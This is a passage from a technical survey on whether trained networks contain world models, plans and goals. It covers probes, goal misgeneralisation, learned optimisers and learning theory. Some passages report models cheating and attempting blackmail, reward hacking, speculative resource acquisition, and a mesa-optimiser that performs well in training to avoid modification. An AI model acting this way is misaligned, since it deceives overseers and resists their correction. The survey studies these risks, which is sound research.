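Wentworth gives no credit for proofs that a system behaves as if it had these parts, such as the good regulator theorem. He also rejects solutions that assume the environment has no hidden states. Richens and colleagues' later theorem would be ruled out for both reasons.

One reader objected that modelling and planning can be impossible to separate. Suppose an agent starts with some plan for the corridor. It repeatedly samples possible values of p_L and p_R and adjusts the plan towards whatever works best for each pair, adjusting it more for pairs that better fit its experience. It should end up with the same plan as an agent that first estimates the probabilities and then plans. But it never stores an overall estimate of p_R, so nobody could find one in its memory. The reader conceded that this method generally takes more computation, so a theorem might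 still hold for the most efficient agents.

The same reader suggested a computer that waits a day and then takes over other machines through a security flaw that its owner discovered. It steers distant parts of the world, but it has no world model and doesn't plan. Another reader replied that this strategy isn't robust because it stops working once someone fixes the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another flaw.

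Garrabrant's version of the question also counts agents in a system's history, such as the hacker who wrote the program or the engineer who filled in the corridor agent's table, so it treats such cases differently. This makes the claim more plausible but less useful for inspecting a trained network. Training is a search process, so every trained network has one in its history, whether or not the network itself contains one.

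### Ruling out tables by their size

Altair's proposal is to exclude lookup tables by limiting the length of the program. He considers all policies of length at most n that fall short of ideal performance by at most δ after t steps, averaged or otherwise combined over a class of environments. The theorem he wants would provide a function ε such that every one of these policies satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

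where struct(π) is his zero-to-one measure of agent structure. This is trivially true if ε is always 1, so the theorem would also have to show that ε approaches zero as the agents run for longer and perform better. The limit n can't be too small, because then no policy would perform well enough to qualify.

Running time matters because a table needs a row for every history, so the table soon exceeds any fixed length. But struct is still undefined, and Altair acknowledges that some policies might perform perfectly in the limit without any agent structure.

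*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how long a table has to be. The most efficient code gives an entry that makes up a share p of the table a length of −log₂ p bits. With N inputs and N outputs, all different, each entry has a share of 1/(2N), so the table needs at least

2N log₂(2N) bits.

A 10,000-bit program that gives the right output for 502 such inputs can't be a table of this kind. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters would have to answer about 200 billion different prompts correctly to pass the same test.

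This bound assumes that the table stores its inputs. A reader of the post pointed out that a program could convert each input into a row number with a simple formula, and that counting the different outputs would give a more reliable bound. For an agent with only two actions, such as the one in the corridor, the output-based bound excludes almost nothing. The post's author agreed that this second bound applies for ruling out any use of a table, but argued that a program whose formula picks the right row has already captured something about the task.

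Ruling out a lookup table also doesn't show which program the network runs. For example, the policy "always move right" is much shorter than any table, but it contains no model or search.

### Language models as tables of circuits

A LessWrong post from March 2026, *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, starts from the puzzle that early-2026 language models seemed capable without much sign of agent structure. In 2019, its author would have expected systems this capable to be almost uncontrollable optimisers.

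The post proposes that a language model contains an enormous number of small circuits that share the same neurons. Each is *shallow*, meaning it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. The model selects circuits that suit the text so far, and one circuit's output can become another's input. Together, the circuits form a lookup table whose rows are small programs instead of answers, so the table can cover far more prompts than it has rows. A bound on the size of ordinary lookup tables therefore doesn't rule it out.

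The evidence is mostly informal. In the author's experience, models try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to work out a better one. When models cheated on tasks or attempted blackmail, their actions seemed opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan. The author speculates that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them.

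Several readers accepted the description but not these conclusions. One pointed out that shallow circuits can be combined into almost any program, since even a single logic gate is a circuit. This seems to be a decisive objection to judging the nature of a system by the size of its parts. A chess program searches through moves, even though each of its logic gates combines only a few bits. Models that reason at length in text can chain many circuits together, and the author admits that this might make the whole argument moot.

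The author also argued that each token (a word or part of a word) passes only about ten bits of information to the next step, too few for a serious search. Readers replied that the model can also use its internal activity from earlier positions in the text, which carries far more information. That activity can only pass from earlier layers to later ones, so the limit is much looser but still exists.

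*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, the rarity of a task should predict failure better for models than for people. One such rare task is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. Researchers could test this prediction without examining a model's internals, provided they decide in advance what counts as similar. But confirming the prediction would support only an as-if attribution, because a system that planned with an inaccurate model of rare situations would show the same pattern.

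Examining a network's internals can also mislead, because the tool used to study the network can make it look more like a lookup table than it is. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers describe replacing parts of a network with *transcoders*, wider components whose features are easier to interpret. They found that transcoders broke addition down into "lookup table" features, but they warn that transcoders can represent a computation differently and less efficiently than the original network does.

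### Probes and edits

The most common tool for finding internal representations is the *probe*, a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. The classifier that identified the domain in ForkWorld was a probe. P-learning instead works from an agent's value estimates. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activity so that the probe's prediction changes, and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

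The best-known example of both steps is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from written records of games, without giving it the board or the rules. A move can turn over many of the opponent's discs, so the record of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

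The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes that were small neural networks had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on an untrained one. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in 2023 that the information was in a simple form, because linear probes work well when they are trained to classify discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, instead of by colour.

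The researchers then edited the network's activity to change a single disc. When predicting which moves were legal on the altered board, the network averaged about 0.1 errors per position with the edit and about 2.7 without it. The edit worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game.

The experiment is strong evidence that Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the current board and uses it, as Li and colleagues' later definition requires. It doesn't show a world model in the narrower sense, because the probes test for the positions of the discs and not for the effects of moves. It also doesn't show a goal, because the network predicts legal moves and nothing in that task favors winning ones.

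Richens and colleagues warn that tests based on interventions may presuppose a causal model. Suppose someone edits a network's record of roadworks and checks whether its forecast of traffic jams changes. If the forecast stays the same, the network may have no model of the traffic, or it may have a world model that records how often roadworks and jams occur together but not which causes which.

### When any network fits any algorithm

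*Causal abstraction* extends these edits to whole algorithms. Here, an algorithm is a set of variables with rules for calculating each one from others. It is an abstraction of a network if one can match its variables to parts of the network's activity so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activity.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two first. The researcher runs it on 1, 2, 3 and then on 5, 5, 1, and copies the activity that supposedly represents the first sum from the second run into the first. If the researcher is right, the network should output 10 + 3 = 13. If it instead adds the last two numbers first, copying the activity for their sum should give 1 + 6 = 7. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. In principle, this test could distinguish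 a network that adds from one that looks up answers in a table and never calculates a partial sum.

A single variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites each layer's activity in new coordinates, and then look for a separate group of coordinates for each variable. Most use linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

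Under fairly weak assumptions, any network can provably match any algorithm perfectly if the map between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables can be complicated enough. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different internal activity, and that some pattern of activity leads to each possible output. The map can then work out the input from the activity and calculate the value the algorithm would give each variable. When that value is swapped for the one from another input, the map can produce activity that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. A perfect match can therefore come from computation done by the map rather than by the network.

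Sutter and colleagues found that this can also happen in practice. In one test, a language model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the correct name. Using flexible maps, they achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained language models with random weights. They got the same kind of match for the smallest trained models they tested, which can't do the task. On a second task, comparing pairs of objects, flexible maps scored over 80% on untrained networks.

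Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the problem but assumes that networks represent information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks represent some information nonlinearly. Researchers therefore have to choose between a test that may miss structure that is present and one that can find any structure in any network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks.

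Untrained networks provide a useful control. Othello-GPT passes this check, because the kind of probe that read the board accurately from the trained network did poorly on the untrained one. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps became enough for a perfect match as training went on. How complicated a map has to be may therefore be better evidence than whether one exists. This also makes the answer a matter of degree, as Altair's measure of structure does.

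### A street map of Manhattan

Probes for the current state don't show whether a network has learned how one state leads to another. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test this using only the sequences a network accepts. They assume the true environment has finitely many states and fixed rules for which moves are possible in each state and where they lead. A network recovers the environment if, after every valid sequence, it can generate every valid continuation and no invalid ones.

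The usual test checks only whether the network's next move is valid. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network which always gets this exactly right has recovered the environment, but one that is nearly always right may be far from recovering it. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

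To tell two states apart, one may have to look many moves ahead. If the first column contains two discs on one board and three on another, with everything else the same, both boards allow the same next 997 moves. Dropping 998 discs into that column is possible only on the first board. Vafa and colleagues therefore look for the shortest continuations that are valid from one state but not from another, and use them in two tests:

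- *Compression*: if two sequences lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both. For example, going east and then north may lead to the same junction as going north and then east.
- *Distinction*: if two sequences lead to different states, the network should accept the continuations that tell them apart after the right sequence only.

Networks usually give every continuation some small probability, so the researchers count a move as accepted only if its probability is above a threshold.

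They applied the tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 stretches of street in their data. The networks chose valid turns nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Probes also seemed to find the taxi's current location in the networks' internal activity. But the networks did poorly on the new tests. The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by each network's outputs and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

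These errors mattered once the taxis had to leave their chosen routes. With detours at 1% of turns, the success rate of a network trained on shortest routes fell from almost 100% to about two thirds. Networks trained on random walks did much better, probably because random walks include turns that a driver seeking the shortest route would avoid. This fits the selection theorems' requirement for varied tasks, since drivers who always take the shortest route never have to recover from a wrong turn.

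The tests check whether the policy determines an accurate map, and here it did not. This doesn't conflict with Richens and colleagues' theorem, because a navigator that can fail after small detours isn't competent at a wide range of goals. The probes support a separate claim, that the networks internally represented the taxi's current location. The networks could do this without representing which streets lead away from that location.

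### What carries over to a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues gave a trained network a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the state, then examined how it generalised. A network that bases its generalisations on the true state should give the same answer on the new task after any two histories that lead to the same state.

Researchers trained a network to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational forces acting on the planets, but the forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. The formulas they fitted to its predictions were meaningless and differed for each sample of solar systems. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were arranged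 differently.

These results show that the networks did not generalise as if they used Newtonian mechanics or the full board, but they are weaker evidence about what the networks represent. A probe or an edit may reveal information that a short period of further training does not, as the earlier work on Othello-GPT suggests. A network trained only on positions also did not need to learn the law of gravity, because orbits can be predicted without any concept of force. Kepler described the planets' paths well before Newton explained them.

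### Belief states in a transformer

The belief state is the natural thing to look for in an agent or predictor that can't see the state. Adam Shai and colleagues looked for it in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a process with a few hidden states.

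One case had three hidden states, so any belief about them is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1 and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Plotting the correct belief after every possible history gives an intricate fractal. The researchers fitted a linear function from the network's internal activity to these points, and its outputs reproduced the fractal. The same method did not work on the network before training.

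A second process shows why this is more than next-symbol prediction. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. After the first bit, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network that only had to predict the next bit would not yet need to track the first bit's value. The correct beliefs still depend on that value, because it affects which sequences can follow. Shai and colleagues could recover such differences from the activity of all the network's layers together, even though a transformer can look back at earlier symbols and so could have put off this calculation.

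This is good evidence that the networks carry belief states internally. But the researchers only decoded the beliefs and did not edit them to see whether predictions changed accordingly, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks use the beliefs in this form. The networks also take no actions, so they have no opportunity to learn what actions do. To update its beliefs correctly, a network must in some way reflect how the hidden states change, but the probes don't show where or how it does so.

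### Plans in a Sokoban player

Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for planning itself in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned entirely from rewards. Its network performs several rounds of internal computation before each move, but its designers did not build in a model of the game or a search procedure.

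The researchers trained linear probes on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions map the agent's future route and the boxes' future movements. The probes recovered both directions, and did so better than similar probes that saw only the board.

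The map changed as the agent computed. Planned routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that wouldn't work. When the agent had to wait at the start of a puzzle, its plans became more accurate before it moved. A stored rule such as "in this position, push right" would not explain that improvement.

The researchers also edited the agent's plans. In puzzles designed to have a short route and a longer one, adding the activity pattern for the longer route usually made the agent take it, so the internal plan affected what the agent did. During training, these plans emerged at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

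This is the clearest case here of an internally represented plan. It also answers part of the agent-structure problem for one network, since the agent evidently constructs and revises plans. But the probes don't separate a world model from the planning process, and the two may be as entangled as in the reader's imaginary agent. The goal in Sokoban is always the same, so the experiment can't show whether the network could plan for a different one, as Wentworth's definition of search requires.

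Knowing what to probe for is harder in less orderly environments. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* studies an agent, again without a built-in model, that searches for food in a simulated world called ForageWorld. The researchers borrow methods that neuroscientists use to relate animals' behaviour to brain activity. They establish what the agent seems to be doing over long stretches of foraging, then look for it in the network.

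## Why it is hard to prove what training will produce

Researchers discovered the Sokoban player's planning by examining it after training. Predicting it beforehand would take a different kind of theorem from the recovery theorems, which start from an agent that is already competent. A theorem about learning would start from a training procedure and prove that it very probably produces such an agent after a certain number of episodes. A reader reviewing *Selection Theorems* calls results about what an optimisation process produces "constructor theorems". Such processes include natural selection and *gradient descent*, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that most reduces its error.

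Theorems like this exist for simple learners. Suppose an engineer's program tries each kind of move in the corridor 880 times and uses the success rates as estimates of p_L and p_R. By a standard inequality, both estimates are within 0.05 of the truth with probability at least 95%. When they are, and the program uses the exit that looks better, its regret is at most 0.1. But the engineer gave this program its world model, and nobody has proved anything comparable for the large networks that developers train by reward.

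### Finite evidence

Developers could instead train an agent and then check its competence, but the theorems require competence at far more goals than anyone can test. In the corridor, a goal can require the agent to visit ten positions in order, which allows 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) sequences. A composite goal can join any selection of these sequences with "or", and the number of possible selections has nearly three million digits.

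Testing a random sample of goals can establish only that the agent does well on average. If an agent succeeds at 10,000 goals drawn at random from a family of a million, the developers can be 95% confident that it would fail at no more than about 300 of the million. But with ten attempts, only ten bets determine p_R, and all ten could be among those failures. Sampling can support Nayebi's assumption of a low average failure rate, as long as the test goals come from the distribution that the theorem averages over. It can't support a bound that holds for every goal unless the developers also assume something about how the agent generalises, because for any list of tests, some policy passes them all and fails everywhere else.

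The recovery also needs data. Richens and Everitt's procedure assumes that the outsider can query the agent's exact policy as often as they like. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments it would take if the agent randomised and each experiment revealed only one choice. If the satnav takes the back road 55% of the time under some shift, an outsider needs a few hundred observations to tell this from an even split. The outsider is looking for the point where the split is even, and each time the gap from 50% halves, the number of observations needed quadruples.

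An agent's own behaviour limits its evidence too. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with a hidden state of 0 or 1. One action resets the state by tossing a fair coin and the other leaves it alone. The agent gets a noisy reading of the state after each action. If the agent can leave the state alone indefinitely, it needs infinitely many belief states, because the readings keep accumulating. If it always resets the state after leaving it alone once or twice, at most seven beliefs occur. A network trained only on the second agent's experience could predict that experience perfectly and still have no basis for predicting a longer run of readings between resets.

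### Goals that the training data leave open

Perfect performance in training can also leave an agent's goal undetermined. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that keep their abilities in an unfamiliar environment but pursue the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. Their formal definition uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new environment but "agent" still explains its behaviour better than "device" does. In a small grid, this test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location was an agent, and 7% for a policy that got stuck when it started from a new place.

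Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Many of the moved coins lie on the way to the end, so most of an agent's successes can be accidental.

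It is less clear that the agent internally represented a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained it using an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times that it got there. The two components had therefore learned to favor different things. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, report evidence that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. The agent behaved as if it wanted to go right, but these findings don't show that it represented going right as a goal.

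In Levine's one-dimensional version of the problem, the agent starts at position 5 in a row of 10, and the coin is at position 10 in every training episode. One reward function gives a point for touching the coin, and another gives a point for reaching position 10. Every policy earns the same reward under both functions in every episode, so a training method that learns only from the reward can't distinguish them. If the coin is later at position 2, where the agent goes will depend on something other than the reward, such as the design of the network.

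Suppose the developers now put the coin at a random position other than 5 in 2% of training episodes. An agent that always moves right misses the coin at four of those nine positions (1 to 4), so it still succeeds in 99.1% of all episodes. A proof that training brings the average failure rate below 1% would not rule this agent out.

In CoinRun, randomising 2% of the training levels still greatly improved generalisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2025) changes the training objective instead. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. In the example above, "always move right" has an average regret of only 0.009, but a regret of 1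 whenever the coin is on the left. In a maze game where the goal was usually in one corner, all versions of the method produced agents that sought the goal itself when only 1% of levels distinguished seeking the goal from going to the corner. The method still needs some such levels and a usable estimate of the agent's regret on them.

Predicting which goal an agent will end up with is difficult even in the row of ten positions. Levine considers networks trained to imitate optimal play. For *linear* policies, which add up weighted inputs and go right if the total is positive, the learned goal depends on how the inputs are encoded and not on the starting weights. Suppose one input is always 1 and the other is the coin's distance to the right of the agent, which is negative if the coin is on the left. In training, the coin is always at least one position to the right. Gradient descent then tends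 towards the weights that, relative to their size, keep the smallest total in training as far above zero as possible. Here those weights are equal, so if the coin is three positions to the left, the total is proportional to 1 − 3 = −2 and the agent correctly goes left.

But if the programmer had measured distance in tens of positions, the constant input would get ten times the weight of the distance, the total would be proportional to 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, and the agent would go right. Changing the units would therefore change the agent's apparent goal. The problem is open for networks of any fixed, finite width, even if the network has only two hidden units and the coin never moves in training.

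Researchers have recently looked for patterns through experiments, without a theorem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to pursue one object, or two objects in successive stages, and then has them choose between two objects. It aims to predict their preferences from their training history, which nobody can yet do reliably. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) induces a similar failure in language models, using multiple-choice questions in which an option's position is tied to whether it is correct. Every training example is factually correct, yet the models come to choose answers that don't match their reasoning.

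### Learned optimisers

Training may also produce a network that itself carries out a search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the standard treatment of this possibility by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A *learned optimiser*, or "mesa-optimiser", is a trained network that does this. Its objective could differ from the one that training rewarded. In the case that most worries Hubinger and colleagues, the network understands that it is in training and performs well to avoid modification, so its performance in training reveals nothing about its objective.

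This is a much stronger claim than saying that an agent's goal has misgeneralised. Langosco and colleagues point out that either can occur without the other. An agent that follows the fixed rule "move right" can misgeneralise without searching for anything, and a learned optimiser could have exactly the objective its developers intended.

Researchers have since found parts of this picture in fairly small networks. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained simplified transformers to solve regression problems by predicting the value for a new input from a few example pairs. A single-layer network learned to compute almost exactly what one step of gradient descent on the examples would produce. Its internal objective was only to fit the examples, which is far from a goal about the outside world. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the chess network Leela Chess Zero in positions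 where it found a single best line of play. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, and interfering with information about future moves made the network play worse.

These networks and the Sokoban player show that ordinary training can produce optimisation and planning inside a network. None of the experiments found an internal objective that conflicted with the training objective, or showed when training *must* produce a search.

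### Choosing among solutions that fit

Large networks can fit even random labels perfectly, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence of how a network will behave on new inputs. That behavior depends on which of the many possible solutions training finds. *Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes which solutions a Bayesian learner favors. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the network's weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive.

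The theory measures how common low-loss settings of a network's weights are, where loss is a measure of error. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If its loss is a² + b², only 0.008% of settings have a loss below 0.0001. If the loss is a²b², 5.6% do, because either weight can take any value as long as the other is close to zero. The *learning coefficient*, λ, describes how quickly this share shrinks as the permitted loss ε falls. The share is roughly proportional to ε^λ, with λ = 1 in the first case and λ = ½ in the second (apart from a logarithmic factor). In this theory, a solution is "simple" if λ is small, regardless of how many weights the network has.

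After n examples, the settings that still matter near a given solution are those whose loss is within about 1/n of that solution's loss, L. Their share of all settings is roughly n^−λ, and the data multiply the probability of each by about e^(−nL). Taking minus the logarithm of the product gives the *free energy*:

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The learner gives more probability to a solution with lower free energy, which combines a penalty for errors with a penalty for complexity. As the number of training examples, n, grows, the penalty for errors grows faster than the penalty for complexity, which grows only logarithmically. A simple but inaccurate solution can therefore be more probable when n is small.

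Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the formula to agents trained by reward. The examples become episodes and regret, G, replaces the loss. We can apply this to the row of ten positions. Let λ be 10 for "always move right" and 30 for "go to the coin". (These values are invented, but it is plausible that the second policy is more complex.) Going to the coin has no regret, so the two policies have equal free energy when

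n / log n = (30 − 10) / G,

where G is the regret of always moving right. Ignoring smaller terms, the learner changes its preference at these points:

| Episodes with a randomly placed coin | Regret of "always move right" | Episodes before "go to the coin" wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
| 2% | 0.009 | About 22,600 |
| 20% | 0.09 | About 1,670 |
| All | 0.44 | About 250 |

The change is abrupt. In the 2% case, the odds favour moving right by hundreds of millions to one after 20,000 episodes, but favour going to the coin by a similar margin after 25,000. If the coin never moves in training, more data only strengthen the preference for the simpler policy.

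Elliott and colleagues looked for such stages in a real network. They trained it to guide a mouse to cheese in an 11-by-11 grid, with the cheese in a random place in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The network first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It later headed for the corner but passed through the cheese if it could on the way, and finally went directly to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, while the estimated learning coefficient, averaged across 25 training runs, rose from 28 to 126 and then 329. With other settings, some runs skipped the middle stage.

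If the researchers had stopped training during the middle stage, they would have had a capable agent that appeared to have the wrong goal. They suggest something similar could happen with agents trained in many environments. Acquiring resources everywhere might be simpler to encode than a separate strategy for each environment, so training might produce that strategy even if it earned slightly less reward. This is speculation, since they ran no experiment to test it.

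The theorem behind the formula also relies on a restrictive assumption that no episode can earn more than the best *expected* return from its starting point. Deterministic environments satisfy this assumption if the network can represent an optimal policy. The corridor violates it because the best chance of achieving the exit goal is 0.8, and an episode that achieves it scores 1. Elliott and colleagues say that relaxing the assumption much further will require new techniques.

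### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. Elliott and colleagues leave open how the two are related, and treat the Bayesian theory as a source of predictions to test. They found the predicted pattern in one small environment, but their experiment doesn't show that the mechanism described by the free-energy formula caused the changes.

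A different mechanism can produce similar stages in a simple network. Levine describes networks that only multiply layers of weights together. If two weights start out equal, their product a approaches its target s according to da/dt = 2a(s − a), in suitable units of time. If a starts near zero, it barely changes for a while and then rises quickly. For s = 1, a takes 2.3 units of time to reach 0.5 from a start of 0.01, and 4.6 units from 0.0001. The wait occurs even with unlimited data, and its length depends on the starting weights. In the Bayesian account, by contrast, the change comes when n is large enough.

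Another problem is that the learning coefficient is defined only where the loss can't fall any further nearby. During the wait, the network is close to a point where the loss is flat but can still fall in some directions. Levine therefore lists finding the right quantity for such points as an open problem, even in these very simple networks.

### Mistakes that can't be undone, and environments that drift

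In some environments, no learning method works reliably. Imagine a machine with two identical buttons, one of which earns a point per press while the other destroys the machine. An agent that doesn't know which is which can learn only by pressing one. If its policy always leads it to press a button eventually, then under at least one of the two possible arrangements it will destroy the machine at least half the time. If it sometimes never presses either button, it earns nothing on those occasions. Richens and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other.

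They also assume that the transition probabilities are fixed. Suppose the corridor's right-hand motor wears out, so that p_R falls from about 0.8 by 0.0001 with each attempt. If an agent averages all its past attempts, its estimate of p_R will fall further behind the true value over time. It could average only recent attempts, but the estimate will be noisy if it uses too few and out of date if it uses too many. The best compromise is about 320 attempts, which leaves a typical error of nearly 0.03 however long the agent runs. An agent that knew the rate of wear could correct for it, but it would then also need a model of the wear.

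### An ideal learner with a bad prior

An agent with unlimited computing power might still not learn everything that can be learned. The best-known model of such an agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which no real computer could run. It gives every computable environment a nonzero prior probability, higher for those with shorter programs. It then updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

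The length of a program depends on the programming language, so AIXI's prior does too. This matters little for pure prediction, because changing the language changes the total error by at most a constant. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts. They constructed "dogmatic" priors under which AIXI follows an arbitrary policy as long as it expects that policy to yield more than a small amount of reward.

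Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 per step and AIXI expects 0.1 per step from always moving left. Its prior assigns 95% probability to a world where any other move leads to zero reward forever. Any other move is then worth at most 0.05 per step, so the agent keeps moving left and never sees evidence against this belief. The prior still gives some probability to every computable environment, including the true one, but that doesn't help because the agent never tries another move.

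Agents that explore at random can escape such a prior. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) cites a proof that a partly randomised version of AIXI eventually becomes optimal in every environment of a very broad class. But "optimal" here means doing as well as is still possible from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has destroyed its machine also counts as optimal.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme addresses both problems by seeking guarantees that hold under weaker or more realistic assumptions. To handle irreversible mistakes, Kosoy (2019) lets the agent hand some decisions to an adviser. The adviser must never make an irreversible mistake and must choose a good action with at least some minimum probability. The agent can then learn which actions are safe by watching the adviser, and Kosoy proves a bound on the agent's regret without assuming that the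 environment is free of traps. The proof requires a trustworthy adviser and covers only finite sets of states, actions and candidate environments.

With Alexander Appel, Kosoy has also developed *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. For example, suppose an agent knows that p_L is 0.6 and that p_R stays between 0.7 and 0.9, but the rule that determines p_R is too complicated for it to model. It can still guarantee at least a 70% chance of success by using the right-hand exit. This makes it possible to prove results about agents that can't describe their whole environment. But these results concern algorithms designed to satisfy them, and they don't cover what gradient descent finds in a large network.

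### Agents inside their environment

An agent especially needs incomplete hypotheses when it is part of the environment it models. The agent in the corridor is outside its environment. A real computer is part of the world, so a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the computer, which would leave the computer no room for anything else. *Embedded Agency* describes this as a failure of *realisability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses.

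Even without realisability, a Bayesian predictor's total loss is never much greater than that of any one of its hypotheses. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/1,000, for example, the predictor loses at most about ten bits more than that hypothesis over any length of time. But if every hypothesis is wrong, the learner's probabilities may fluctuate forever, and its conclusions about causes may be mistaken. No comparable bound is known for AIXI's actions without realisability.

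An embedded agent's model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders look at each map and then build the road differently, so no map can be correct, however much the mapmaker learns. The recovery theorems exclude such cases because they assume fixed transition probabilities, which can't depend on what the agent believes.

### The cost of planning

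Even with a correct model, an agent may not act competently, because working out what to do can take too much computation. If the agent sees the state, the time needed to compute an optimal policy grows moderately with the number of states and actions. Hidden states make this much harder. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies for a task of only ten steps, because the agent can respond differently to every sequence of observations.

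Clever methods avoid checking every possibility, but they have limits. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning for a fixed number of steps under partial observability is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Almost all computer scientists believe that some of these problems take an impractical amount of time. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

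If the usual conjectures are true, no training method can produce a practical agent that is optimal in every environment with hidden states. These results are about the worst cases, and many environments are easier. Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi (2022) found a much faster planning method for environments whose observations reveal enough about the hidden state. A theorem about learning would need a similar restriction that real environments satisfy.
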